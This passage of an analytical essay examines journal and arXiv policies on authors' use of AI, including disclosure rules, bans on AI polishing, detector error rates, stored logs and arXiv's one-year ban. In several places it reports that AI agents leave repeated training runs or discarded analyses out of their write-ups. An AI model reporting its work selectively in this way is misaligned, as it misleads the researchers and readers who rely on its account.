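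All five treat disclosure mainly as a way to protect research integrity, since it tells readers how a paper came about. Disclosure does not excuse bad research, and the publisher John Benjamins' *AI Policy* (2026) states explicitly that faking results or plagiarising remains unethical whatever authors declare. ICMJE warns that editors may in some circumstances treat a failure to disclose AI use as misconduct. Under the Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, the society may retract an article if it discovers undisclosed AI use after publication.

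Journals sometimes relax their rules. In January 2023, Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, banned AI-generated text and classed violations as scientific misconduct. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reports that, from November 2023, authors could use AI-written text if they declared it. At first they also had to provide the full prompt. The journals now ask for the model's name and version.

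### Where the publishers disagree

*Science* lets authors use AI to collect references without disclosing it, while JAMA Network forbids them to use AI even to format the reference list. JAMA's editors had been receiving more papers with fabricated references, and the Lancet audit found the same problem well beyond their journals.

JAMA's rule is nevertheless aimed at the wrong thing. A reference suggested by a language model is fine if the author has read the work, and one copied by hand from another paper's bibliography may be wrong. Editors also cannot tell which tool formatted a correct reference. Journals could address bad references directly by requiring authors to confirm that they have looked up every cited work, and by running software to spot cited works that cannot be found. Still, the ban is easy to understand and might stop some careless authors from asking a chatbot for sources.

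JAMA's ban on AI-drafted opinion pieces and letters has a better rationale. Editors had noticed a surge in both, often from people without expertise in the topic. Much of the value of an opinion piece depends on whose judgement it expresses, whereas anyone can check a trial's data. The ban therefore helps limit output as well as protect integrity. But it also stops an experienced doctor with little time to write from using AI to turn notes into a letter, even if every opinion in it is the doctor's own.

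Publishers also differ on whether authors must disclose AI language editing. PLOS and *Science* exempt it. Elsevier exempts basic corrections but asks authors to declare substantial changes to sentence structure. Springer Nature now asks authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing, which it did not require as recently as March, according to Enago's *Springer AI Guidelines* (2026). Authors who submit a paper to a Springer Nature journal after *Science* rejects it may need to disclose edits they had no reason to record earlier.

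Springer Nature sorts AI uses by risk instead of by tool. It permits green uses because they don't influence scientific judgement, requires human checks and disclosure for amber ones, and prohibits red ones. This is sensible in principle, because the same chatbot can correct a comma or invent a dataset. But the examples are debatable, because the company lists data cleaning as green, and that term could cover dropping outliers until an effect appears as well as removing duplicate rows.

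Most restrictions on AI-generated images concern pictures that serve as evidence. If AI adds a band to a photograph of a protein test, readers see a result that nobody obtained, whereas they don't take an AI-made flow chart as an observation. Elsevier accordingly lets authors use AI to make timelines and workflow diagrams, but not microscope or patient images. *Science* is stricter than this reasoning requires, since its authors need an editor's permission even for an illustrative diagram.

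### Who contributed more?

Disclosure rules do not limit how much of a paper AI may produce. The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) set a limit in July 2026, in a policy that Akira Kato's *Generating the New World* (2026) quotes and criticises. A submission must contain a significant intellectual contribution, and the named authors' share of it must "clearly outweigh" the AI's. A paper fails if the AI did something that would have earned a person co-authorship.

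Editors can ask what credit a person would have received for the AI's work. This seems more precise than asking whether AI "replaced" the author, and the comparison is familiar to editors. A student who fixes footnotes is usually thanked in the acknowledgments, while a colleague who supplies the main argument becomes a co-author.

Kato doubts that the comparison is clear even among people. A research assistant who only collects the relevant literature must still decide what is relevant, and in law that can require substantive judgement. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler has urged academics to discuss co-authorship with their assistants from the start, which Kato takes as a sign that an outsider, such as an editor, cannot easily settle the matter afterwards. Kato also points out that EJIL describes the authors' contribution as "intellectual" but does not use the word for the AI's, which weakens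 the comparison with a human colleague.

The vagueness is a serious problem because authors have a duty to disclose and may face severe sanctions. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system for objections to an argument, rejects nine and rewrites the article around the tenth. The AI supplied the key objection, but the lawyer recognised its value and did the rest of the work. Fair-minded editors could easily disagree about whether a human who made that one suggestion should have been a co-author.

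In other cases the test has a clear result that some people will dislike. A human who had supplied the central idea of the primitive-sets paper would certainly have been a co-author, so the paper would fail EJIL's test, even though eight people rebuilt the argument, extended it and can explain it. It would pass a rule based on accountability. EJIL's test protects the place of human thought in scholarship, but it would exclude some work that is correct and well understood. That loss is probably smaller in legal scholarship, where articles mostly offer interpretations and arguments, than it would be in mathematics.

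Kato worries that other journals will copy EJIL's approach and slow changes that scholarship needs. In *Against the Suspicion of Machines*, d'Aspremont (2026) recalls an earlier alarm in the same field. About fifteen years ago, he called academic blogging a "hazardous tool" because it seemed to threaten slow, peer-reviewed scholarship.

International relations journals are moving in EJIL's direction. By autumn 2026, 35 of them had joined IA over AI ("Intellectual Authorship over Artificial Intelligence"). They say they value human intellectual labour over AI in what they accept, though each keeps its own detailed policy. The commitment gives researchers some protection against competition from machines, but it is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy alone.

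### Chinese journals that refuse even polishing

Several Chinese journals went further in October 2026. Zhong Yuhao's *Several Journals Refuse AI Involvement in Writing Manuscripts, Even Polishing* (2026, in Chinese) reports that *Wutaishan Research* will reject any paper that AI has generated, rewritten, polished or translated. Its editors had received manuscripts with empty, repetitive prose and disjointed arguments. Some contained altered quotations, nonexistent sources and invented historical facts. Depending on the severity of the violation, the journal may also restrict or ban the author's future submissions.

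Shenyang Normal University's three journals, which cover social science, education and natural science, have temporarily stopped accepting papers that authors wrote, rewrote or polished with AI. The editors say that undisclosed AI use in a growing number of manuscripts has made papers harder to judge and harmed academic integrity.

The editors of *Youth Journal* (*Qingnian Xuebao*) give the more philosophical reason that an idea cannot be separated from its expression, so an article written partly by AI cannot fully show the author's original thinking. They invite "hand-rubbed" (slang for handmade) submissions. They also admit that they cannot reliably detect AI involvement, even in articles they have already published.

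Other Chinese journals reserve "core" work for people and allow AI to do the rest. Yue Huairang's *Several Journals Issue Rules on AI Use* (August 2026, in Chinese) reports that *Consumer Economics* requires authors to do the research design, theory, argument, data analysis and conclusions themselves. They may use AI to search the literature, proofread, format and polish if they disclose the tool and how they used it. *Vocational and Technical Education* also requires people to pose the research question, write the main content and interpret the results.

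This approach also exists outside China. Acta Orthopaedica's *AI policy* limits AI in the writing process to improving readability and language. Authors may not leave the literature review to a language model or let it draw scientific conclusions.

Journals disagree, however, about which tasks are "core". *Consumer Economics* includes data analysis, while Zhong describes other Chinese journals that count it among the non-core tasks for which authors may use AI. An economist who uses an agent to run regressions could therefore follow one journal's rules and break another's.

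The harshest penalties apply to fabricated references. Yue Huairang's *AI-Invented Historical Sources and Fake References Keep Appearing* (October 2026, in Chinese) describes the penalties at *Science Technology and Engineering*. If the journal's editors confirm a fabrication before acceptance, they reject the paper and add the authors to a misconduct database. If the paper has already been accepted, they cancel publication, and if it has been published, they retract it. They also restrict submissions from all the authors involved, banning them from the society's journals for three to five years or permanently, and may notify employers and funders.

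The definition of fabrication is broad, covering invented works, real works cited for claims they do not make, and long lists of sources the authors never read. It applies whether a person or a chatbot produced the reference, so the editors can enforce it without proving that anyone used AI, which makes it more practical than a ban on polishing. Punishing all the authors seems harsh on a junior colleague who only ran the experiments, but it gives every author a reason to check the bibliography.

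### Authors writing in a second language

A ban on polishing text with AI most disadvantages researchers who write in a second language. Those who understand the science but write awkwardly must pay an editor, ask a colleague for help or risk irritating the referees. Research and Science Today's *AI Assisted Writing in Scholarly Manuscripts* recognises AI's value to such researchers and does not penalise them for using it if they disclose it.

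The objection is especially strong because journals have long accepted papers that professional editors have polished. If a human editor may correct a paper's grammar without becoming an author, it is hard to see why the same correction makes the paper unoriginal when software suggests it. The only difference may be that software costs far less, so banning it favours people with money or connections.

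*Youth Journal*'s reasoning is persuasive for some fields. In an essay on history or philosophy, the choice between "revolt" and "revolution" can be part of the argument, so an author who lets a machine choose has given up some of the thinking. The reasoning is much less persuasive for a chemistry paper, because polishing a sentence doesn't change the measured temperature. Shenyang Normal University's ban also covers its natural science journal.

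A better defence of the ban is that polishing can change the meaning. A model asked to improve a paragraph may turn "may reduce" into "reduces" or add a claim because it sounds natural. Authors with a weak grasp of the language are the least likely to notice. A less restrictive safeguard would require authors to keep the unpolished draft and produce it on request. Some journals already have similar rules for images. The history journal *Shilin* requires authors to provide original scans if its editors ask for them, and *JAMA* requires them to keep unedited versions of clinical images.

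The burden also depends on a journal's language. The Chinese journals with these bans publish mainly in Chinese, which is most of their authors' first language. The same ban at an international English-language journal would burden a large part of the world's researchers, because English is not their first language.

Disclosure rules have a milder version of the problem. Elsevier's policy requires authors to declare AI help with restructuring sentences, but not with correcting a few commas. Second-language authors need help with restructuring more often. Under Springer Nature's policy, they would declare copy editing on nearly every paper, while many native speakers would have nothing to report. This does little harm if editors treat the declaration as routine, but RheumNow reports that some authors avoid disclosure because they fear a biased review.

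### Correct work and the cost of checking it

Rules that reserve analysis for people can exclude sound research. Suppose an economist gives an AI agent a public dataset, and the agent chooses a suitable model, finds an effect and supplies code that anyone can rerun. The economist checks the work and agrees with the result. *Consumer Economics* would refuse the paper because a person did not do the analysis. Elsevier would allow it if the economist described the AI's role in the Methods section in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

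Elsevier's rule is clearly better in this case for someone who wants as many accurate findings as possible. *Consumer Economics* could reply that the case is too favourable, since agents can leave repeated attempts out of their write-ups, as Epoch AI found. If the economist's agent tried forty models and reported one, the published code would run and still mislead readers. Naming the tool and its version would not reveal the other thirty-nine. A disclosure rule would do more for accuracy if it also required authors to report how many analyses the agent ran. Editors could then accept the sound paper and identify the misleading one, as long as the authors kept and shared honest records.

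Reserving analysis for people may also keep researchers in practice. Journals are badly placed to ensure this, because their editors see the finished paper and not the author's education.

Permissive rules shift work to editors and referees. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year with 50 references each, and confirming that a cited work exists takes two minutes. Checking every reference by hand would take about 1,700 hours, nearly a year of full-time work for one person. Software can do most of this checking, but someone still has to read a cited paper to see whether it supports the claim.

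*Science* combines fairly permissive rules with checks on papers. Manusights reports that the journal's editors use software to detect plagiarism and may use another program to screen images. Phelan (2026) adds in *First Editorial of 2026* that the journal has worked with a company called DataSeer to assess whether authors share their data and code as required. Shared data and code let other researchers repeat an analysis, whether a person or an AI system did it.

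## Does disclosure work?

Almost every journal with a policy on AI writing relies on authors to report their own use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers, and found that AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. The study also included a full-text search of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, which found only 76 that disclosed using AI for writing.

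### Policies and AI writing in 5,114 journals

The journals all rank in the top quarter of their fields by citation impact. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. The other 1,529 had no policy on authors' use of AI for writing. By October, nearly 800 more had begun to require disclosure.

He and Bu estimated AI use from the adjectives in abstracts. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1 of every 1,000 abstracts that people write and in 21 of every 1,000 that a language model writes. If it appears in 5 of every 1,000 abstracts in a given month, the best guess is that a fifth of them are AI-written. The full method uses all the adjectives at once and picks the share that best fits the counts. It gives an estimate for a whole group of papers, but it cannot identify which papers used AI or distinguish a polished paragraph from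 a generated one.

Monthly growth was slightly slower in journals with policies (0.042 against 0.059 on a logarithmic scale), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.722). The comparison is also weak evidence about whether policies affect growth, because He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy and so could not compare its papers before and after. A journal that introduced its policy in late 2024 counts as having one throughout, although most of its papers in the data are older. Journals that were already receiving a lot of AI-written text may also have been the first to adopt policies, which could hide a real effect.

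Most of these policies were never meant to reduce AI use, since 96.8% of the journals that require disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing. A fairer test is whether authors disclose that use, and the policies do worse on it. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, but He and Bu estimated that AI use was by then about 40 times as common as disclosure. About 70% of all the journals had a policy, and those journals published two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use. That is roughly the share one would expect if policies made no difference, though 76 papers are too few to be sure.

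Some papers without a disclosure statement still follow their journal's rules. PLOS and *Science*, for example, don't require disclosure of language polishing, which can leave the same telltale adjectives as full generation. He and Bu also searched only the published text, so they missed disclosures made only in a cover letter or on a submission form.

### Higher rates where authors have to answer

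Medical journals that ask every author whether they used AI get more disclosures. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues studied 49 BMJ Group journals, which made the question compulsory in April 2024. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues studied 13 JAMA Network journals in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. A later reply from the JAMA team, *Author AI Disclosure*, gives the disclosure rates for both groups.

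Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, collected statements from EMNLP, a language processing conference, and ICLR, a machine learning conference.

| Source | Papers | How authors disclosed | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published papers, 2023 to early 2025 | In the published text | 0.1% |
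| *Author AI Disclosure* | Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, 2024 | Compulsory question | 5.7% |
| *Author AI Disclosure* | Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, 2023 to 2025 | Compulsory question | Up to 6% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | In the paper or on a checklist | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | Usually in a separate section | 64% |

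Part of the difference must come from the field, since computer scientists are used to these tools. But how a journal or conference asks probably matters too. ICLR has made the section compulsory for 2027. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read 160 of these sections in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* and found none in which the authors said they had used no AI.

The medical rates still look too low. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers say they use AI in their work, although they may not use it on every paper. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA study, told MedPage Today (2026) that AI use is "absolutely underreported". In *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, Price (2025) quotes a Nature report on the American Association for Cancer Research, which screened its submissions with software that found probable AI text in 23%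 of abstracts from 2024. Fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the association required them to.

A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee that the statements are useful. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions. It said that a language model had only polished the writing and that the authors took full responsibility. This may have been true of some of those papers, but the authors evidently hadn't written the statement to describe their own work.

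### Why authors stay silent

An author gains by staying silent when the expected loss from disclosing is greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose a biologist has let an AI agent run her analysis, and a published paper is worth $10,000 to her career. She thinks disclosing the agent would cut her chance of acceptance from 30% to 25%, an expected loss of $500. If she says nothing, she has a 1% chance of being caught, and a retraction and a ban would cost her $30,000, so her expected loss is $300, which is $200 less than if she disclosed.

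The journal could make disclosure cheaper than silence by doubling either the penalty or the chance of catching her, which would raise the expected cost of silence from $300 to $600. It could also persuade reviewers to be less suspicious. If disclosure lowered her chance of acceptance by only two percentage points, it would cost her $200, which is less than the current $300 expected cost of silence.

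The calculation leaves out conscience, which keeps many people honest even when lying would benefit them. It also assumes that authors know the rules. The JAMA team suspects that authors disagree about which uses need disclosing, and RheumNow mentions unfamiliarity with disclosure.

The same biologist would lose almost nothing by admitting to a grammar check. Authors therefore have the most reason to hide the uses that readers most need to know about. Castellacci and colleagues predict this pattern for voluntary disclosure, and the ICLR conference statements are consistent with it, since 96.5% mention editing and 2.1% mention generating synthetic data. But editing is also much more common than generating synthetic data, so these figures cannot be used to measure how much authors concealed.

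Castellacci and colleagues compare undisclosed AI use to the overuse of a shared resource. The author bears the disadvantages of disclosing, while everyone who relies on the literature shares the benefit, so appeals to honesty have had little effect.

### Do readers and reviewers mark down disclosed AI use?

The biologist's fear has some basis. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that revealing AI assistance lowers the perceived quality of a manuscript by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway with 402 members of the American public. The participants thought it less acceptable for a scientist to delegate research tasks to a language model than to a doctoral student, and they expected the results to be less accurate. They did not know how the scientist had checked the output, and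 experts might have responded differently.

In a 2026 experiment that Leysen and colleagues summarise, machine learning experts read abstracts written by people, written by a model, or edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three kinds higher than those who had to guess, and they most often preferred the edited version. Telling readers about AI use may sometimes reassure them, because they would suspect it anyway.

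Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They tested this with AI reviewers, using 150 real ICLR 2027 submissions and changing only the section on AI use. Some versions said the authors had used no AI, or had used it for polishing, coding or research advice. Others said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step, or that AI had done everything. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews.

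Using AI for polishing, coding or research advice made no significant difference to the ratings of any of the six reviewers. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when an agent had run the experiments, by between 0.11 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. All six gave lower ratings when AI had done everything.

A small drop in rating can get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, disclosing the agent caused 8 to 18 percentage points more of the initially accepted papers to be rejected than a second review alone. That is about two to five papers in every hundred submitted, which puts the biologist's estimate of five points at the high end of the range. The experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use, and it described the agent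 more bluntly than most real disclosures do.

Leysen and colleagues call this a bias because the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. The reviewers were arguably being sensible. Epoch AI's agents barely mentioned their repeated training runs, so a reader who cannot inspect an agent's work has some reason to trust it less. But the penalty falls only on authors who admit to using an agent. Reviewers who want to protect accuracy would do better to ask for the code and a list of every run.

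### What a detector can prove

Editors might use AI detectors to raise the chance of catching authors who break the rules. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts and has a detector that catches 90% of the papers that break its disclosure rule and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. How much the editors can trust a flag depends on how many authors break the rule.

| | 30% break the rule | 2% break the rule |
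|---|---|---|
| Papers that break the rule | 3,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 2,700 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 97% | 65% |

This is the same calculation as the positive predictive value of a scientific finding. A journal that bans all AI-written text might be near the first column, and one that bans only papers written entirely by AI might be near the second. In the second case, an editor who rejected every flagged paper would wrongly reject one in three of them. A preprint server or funder that acted on detector scores alone would face the same problem.

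Errors may also be more common for some writers than others. He and Bu warn that their own word-based methods can misclassify the habits of second-language writers, or the formulaic prose of some technical fields, as AI-generated. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest second-language writers instead of 1%. If all 10,000 manuscripts came from such writers and 2% broke the rule, the detector would wrongly flag 490 manuscripts, and only 27% of its flags would be right. Mirończuk describes a related problem, the "style tax", in which researchers simplify their grammar and write blander prose so that their work won't be mistaken for AI.

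Detectors also miss some AI-generated text. He and Bu found that the online detector ZeroGPT tends to flag only text with strong signs of AI, and gives low scores to text that AI has lightly edited or that mixes human and machine writing. Detectors may therefore miss a generated draft that its author has rewritten, while flagging a paper that someone wrote without AI in a second language.

Developers of newer detectors report false-positive rates well below 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, about 95% of flags would be correct even if only 2% of papers broke the rule. But even a perfect detector of AI wording could not reliably identify misconduct, because it would flag an author who polished her own prose with the journal's permission and miss one who wrote up an agent's invented data by hand.

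An AI-detection score also gives the accused author nothing specific to answer. Li Tong, a professor at Renmin University, told China Youth Daily about a student whose thesis scored 70% and who wanted to know which sentence came from AI and what the evidence was. Wu Di, a Chinese journal editor quoted in the same article, treats a high score only as a reason to look further. His office asks for the original data, images and analysis code, and for an account of how the authors used AI. These can expose invented results whether or not a machine wrote the text.

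Disclosure can help an honest author. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that a statement made at submission is evidence in the author's favour if a detector later flags the paper. This partly offsets the biologist's expected loss.

### "We used AI" tells readers little

An honest disclosure statement can still be too vague to use. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed a 2025 survey that asked 3,785 doctoral researchers in science, engineering and medicine how comfortable they were using AI for five research tasks. About 52% were comfortable using it to summarise literature. Half were uncomfortable using it to write an article, and half were uncomfortable using it to collect and analyse data.

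Angelini and Lyrvall then used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. It produced four groups:

- **Division of labour (44%):** fairly comfortable with AI for finding and summarising literature, but less so for writing, analysis and experimental design.
- **Status quo (34%):** uncomfortable with AI in all five tasks.
- **All-purpose (16%):** comfortable with AI in all five.
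- **Undecided (7%):** mostly answered "don't know".

The largest group of readers accepts AI for some tasks and distrusts it for others. From a sentence such as "the authors used ChatGPT in preparing this work", they cannot tell which kind of task was involved. Readers who distrust AI may assume it was used for something they object to, which hurts an author who only used it to summarise some papers. Angelini and Lyrvall conclude that disclosure may provide limited information unless it names the activity.

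The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for doctoral researchers in general. The survey also measured comfort rather than approval. Someone may feel uneasy about using AI for statistics because they don't know how to check the results, but see nothing wrong with a statistician using it.

### Statements by task

The policy researcher Gao Yandong told China Youth Daily that a disclosure should say at which step authors used AI, what role it played and what checks they made. Several groups have designed forms to collect these details. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) presents a tool that turns an author's answers on a structured form into a statement. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* suggests dropdown menus of AI uses and checks, or treating AI use as an ordinary part of the Methods section.

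The difficulty is deciding which AI-assisted tasks researchers should disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, writing or editing code 2.96 and finding literature 2.46. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure compulsory for tasks that score at least 3.5 and optional for those below 2.5.

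These ratings are a poor guide to risk. Code would fall in the middle group, where disclosure is only recommended, yet a single bug can change every result in a paper. Castellacci and colleagues offer a better test, which multiplies the probability of an AI error going unnoticed by the harm it would do if it spread. Grammar corrections score low, because the author can see a bad sentence and it misleads few people. An error in statistical analysis or code may go unnoticed unless someone repeats the work, so these uses score high.

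A form with specific questions also gives authors less excuse for not disclosing AI use. An author who used AI in her analysis can tell herself that a vague rule didn't cover it, but she would have to lie to tick "no AI used in the analysis". However, a standard template may produce more boilerplate like that in 95 ICLR papers, and editors still cannot check the answers.

Specific questions also increase the author's expected loss from disclosing, because "an agent ran the analysis" sounds worse than "we used AI tools". Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences collect the statement but keep it from AI reviewers. If no reviewer saw it, disclosing would not lower the biologist's chance of acceptance, and even a 1% chance of being caught would make honesty worthwhile. But human reviewers would lose a useful hint about which parts of a paper to check. An editor could give them the statement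 after they submitted their first ratings.

Task-by-task statements mainly serve research integrity. They serve accuracy only if someone uses them to decide what to check.

### A stored record of the work

Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, want authors to keep evidence of their AI use instead of only disclosing it. They build on the research object, a package that holds a study's data, software and workflow together with its results. They would add the model's name, version and settings, the prompts and outputs, and a record of what people changed. A one-page card would summarise the package for readers.

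They demonstrated it on a literature review. A person read the papers and wrote notes on each one, and a language model organised the notes into a draft. The model was instructed to cite only the papers provided and to mark any claim the notes did not support. The authors checked the result, and the software stored each step.

Such a record could expose misconduct that disclosure statements miss. In the earlier example of the economist's agent, a complete log would include the thirty-nine models missing from the paper. Stored records would therefore support both accuracy and integrity.

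They would work only if the log were complete and genuine. Binkyte and colleagues propose storing a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can show that a log has not changed since its author stored it, but not that the author stored every log. The economist could run thirty-nine models on another account and leave those logs out.

Logs may also contain patients' details, unpublished ideas or security flaws. Binkyte and colleagues suggest giving reviewers only a summary and the hashes, and letting a trusted auditor see redacted logs. They have demonstrated the design once, and acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether the records help reviewers.

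Requiring authors to disclose every prompt could make disclosure rarer. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even modest AI use over a writing project can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts. Finding, redacting and organising them may take many hours, and some otherwise honest authors would declare nothing. In the biologist's case, ten hours of paperwork at $40 an hour would add $400 to the cost of disclosure.

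The essay *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice* argues for publishing prompts and responses where feasible, on the grounds that no author can fully verify that generated text credits its sources and readers deserve a warning. But a prompt such as "make this paragraph clearer" would not help anyone trace an uncredited idea. The case for publishing records is much stronger when an agent runs experiments, because its software can log each run automatically and the runs left out of a paper affect how readers should interpret the result.

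### Responsibility without disclosure

A few journals no longer require disclosure. He and Bu quote the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, which doesn't ask authors to disclose AI use because its editors cannot screen for AI use consistently. The *Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists* makes disclosure optional and holds authors solely responsible for coding errors, wrong facts and plagiarism that result from AI.

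This approach doesn't disadvantage honest authors or require second-language writers to reveal that they had help. It also suits anyone who wants as many accurate findings as possible, because it doesn't penalize a sound paper for how its authors produced it.

Mirończuk gives another reason to put less weight on disclosure. A disclosure statement records that an author used a model, but does not show that the author can understand, justify and defend the resulting claims. The doctoral student with the machine-checked proof could disclose everything and still be unable to defend the proof's central step.

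Responsibility for errors deters authors only if someone is likely to find the errors. Readers can look up a fabricated reference in minutes, but they may never discover the analyses that an agent ran and left out. Without disclosure, hiring committees would also find it harder to tell what an applicant can do unaided, which would weaken protections for human researchers' jobs and training.

Journals could set different disclosure rules for different uses of AI. They would lose very little by dropping disclosure for language editing. They have good reason to require a specific statement and a log of every run when an agent runs an analysis, since an author's promise to answer for errors means little if nobody else can find those errors.

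## What happens when preprint servers limit submissions?

Journals can ask authors for logs and raw data because editors and referees spend hours on a paper they take seriously. Preprint servers post papers after a much quicker check, and they are running short of people to do the checking. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 per 100.

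The monthly total had doubled once before, from 9,869 in September 2016, but that took eight years. It grew about 10% a year until 2024 and has grown about 40% a year since. A volunteer organisation might be able to recruit 10% more moderators every year, but probably not 40% more.

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees who decide whether a paper belongs on the server and meets basic scholarly standards. The research institute Data & Society describes their method as closer to "career review" than to peer review. A moderator who knew a subfield could often tell from one look whether an author had engaged with earlier work. A paper announcing that Einstein was wrong, with no sign that its author understood why physicists think otherwise, would fail. Language models make that one look less informative, because they can give almost any paper the vocabulary, structure and reference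 list of its field.

### Surveys, position papers and new authors

In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped considering review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, unless authors can show that the paper has already passed peer review. The section had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes arXiv's complaint that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. It had never routinely accepted either type of paper, but moderators had made exceptions for interesting ones by known researchers.

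Surveys were a sensible place to start because a language model can write one from published abstracts without running an experiment, and delaying a survey usually does less harm than delaying a discovery. But researchers who write a good survey must now wait for a journal or conference to accept it before they can post it.

arXiv next restricted who could submit. Until 21 January 2026, first-time authors needed only an email address from a reputable research institution. Since then, an established arXiv author in the same field has had to endorse each newcomer, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was to curb the growing number of fraudulent submissions.

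The rule is easier to meet for people who already have colleagues. According to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, mathematicians may get automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. A doctoral student who has published with a supervisor can therefore qualify quickly, while an outsider has to persuade a stranger to endorse them. Liam Price, the amateur whose prompt produced the primitive-sets proof, ended up with expert co-authors who could submit the paper. Someone with an equally good argument but no such contacts might not get it onto arXiv.

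An independent researcher raised this problem in an *Open Letter* (2026) and proposed that arXiv hold unendorsed papers in a provisional queue until its staff could review them. The researcher had disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied, "we cannot make exceptions". The queue would be fairer to outsiders, but it would give arXiv's staff more papers to review.

### A one-year ban for unchecked AI output

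On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted AI output without checking it. His examples, as reported by 404 Media, include fabricated references and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers.

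Authors may still use AI to draft, edit or analyse, as The Next Web points out, and arXiv asks them to report any significant use. The ban penalises them for failing to check what the AI produced. arXiv's code of conduct already made everyone who signs a paper responsible for all of its contents, regardless of how they were produced.

A case at arXiv begins when either its software flags a suspicious paper or a reader complains about one that has already appeared, according to CERN Courier (2026). A moderator then documents the problem, the section chair has to confirm it, and the authors can appeal, as The Verge (2026) reports.

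Dietterich said that, after the year ends, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference would have to accept an author's papers before arXiv did. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a milder practice to CERN Courier. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv imposes the peer-review condition in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension. It typically lifts the condition after three papers that meet it.

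This standard of evidence avoids the main weakness of AI detectors because an accused author can respond to a specific line, for example by producing a cited work that was questioned. A second-language writer who used AI only to polish a paper is not at risk. The human check also matters because software can garble genuine references, as İlter's did in his mistaken audit of survey papers. But the ban catches only careless authors. Someone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and looks up every citation can still submit invented data.

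Dietterich argued that if authors have not checked the AI's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is a reasonable rule for a moderator with a few minutes per paper, although a bad bibliography does not prove that the findings are false.

The ban normally covers all co-authors who agreed to appear on the paper. Fraudulent papers sometimes list people without their knowledge, and arXiv generally refers such cases to the institutions concerned. It also makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members. It would let the collaboration find and discipline whoever posted the paper, though arXiv might suspend that person too. Sigurðsson said that in several cases a member had posted a paper without internal clearance or an outsider had added a collaboration's name without telling it.

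### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the one-year ban because science has many rules and few ways to enforce them. She thinks it will mainly affect paper mills. Others considered a year too harsh for a first offence. Both views appear in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

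In the same article, Reese Richardson of Northwestern University raises a more practical objection. The audit of fabricated references by Zhao and colleagues implies that thousands of arXiv papers a year will contain them. Decisions and appeals will take a great deal of staff time if arXiv pursues every case, but authors will have little reason to worry if it pursues only a few.

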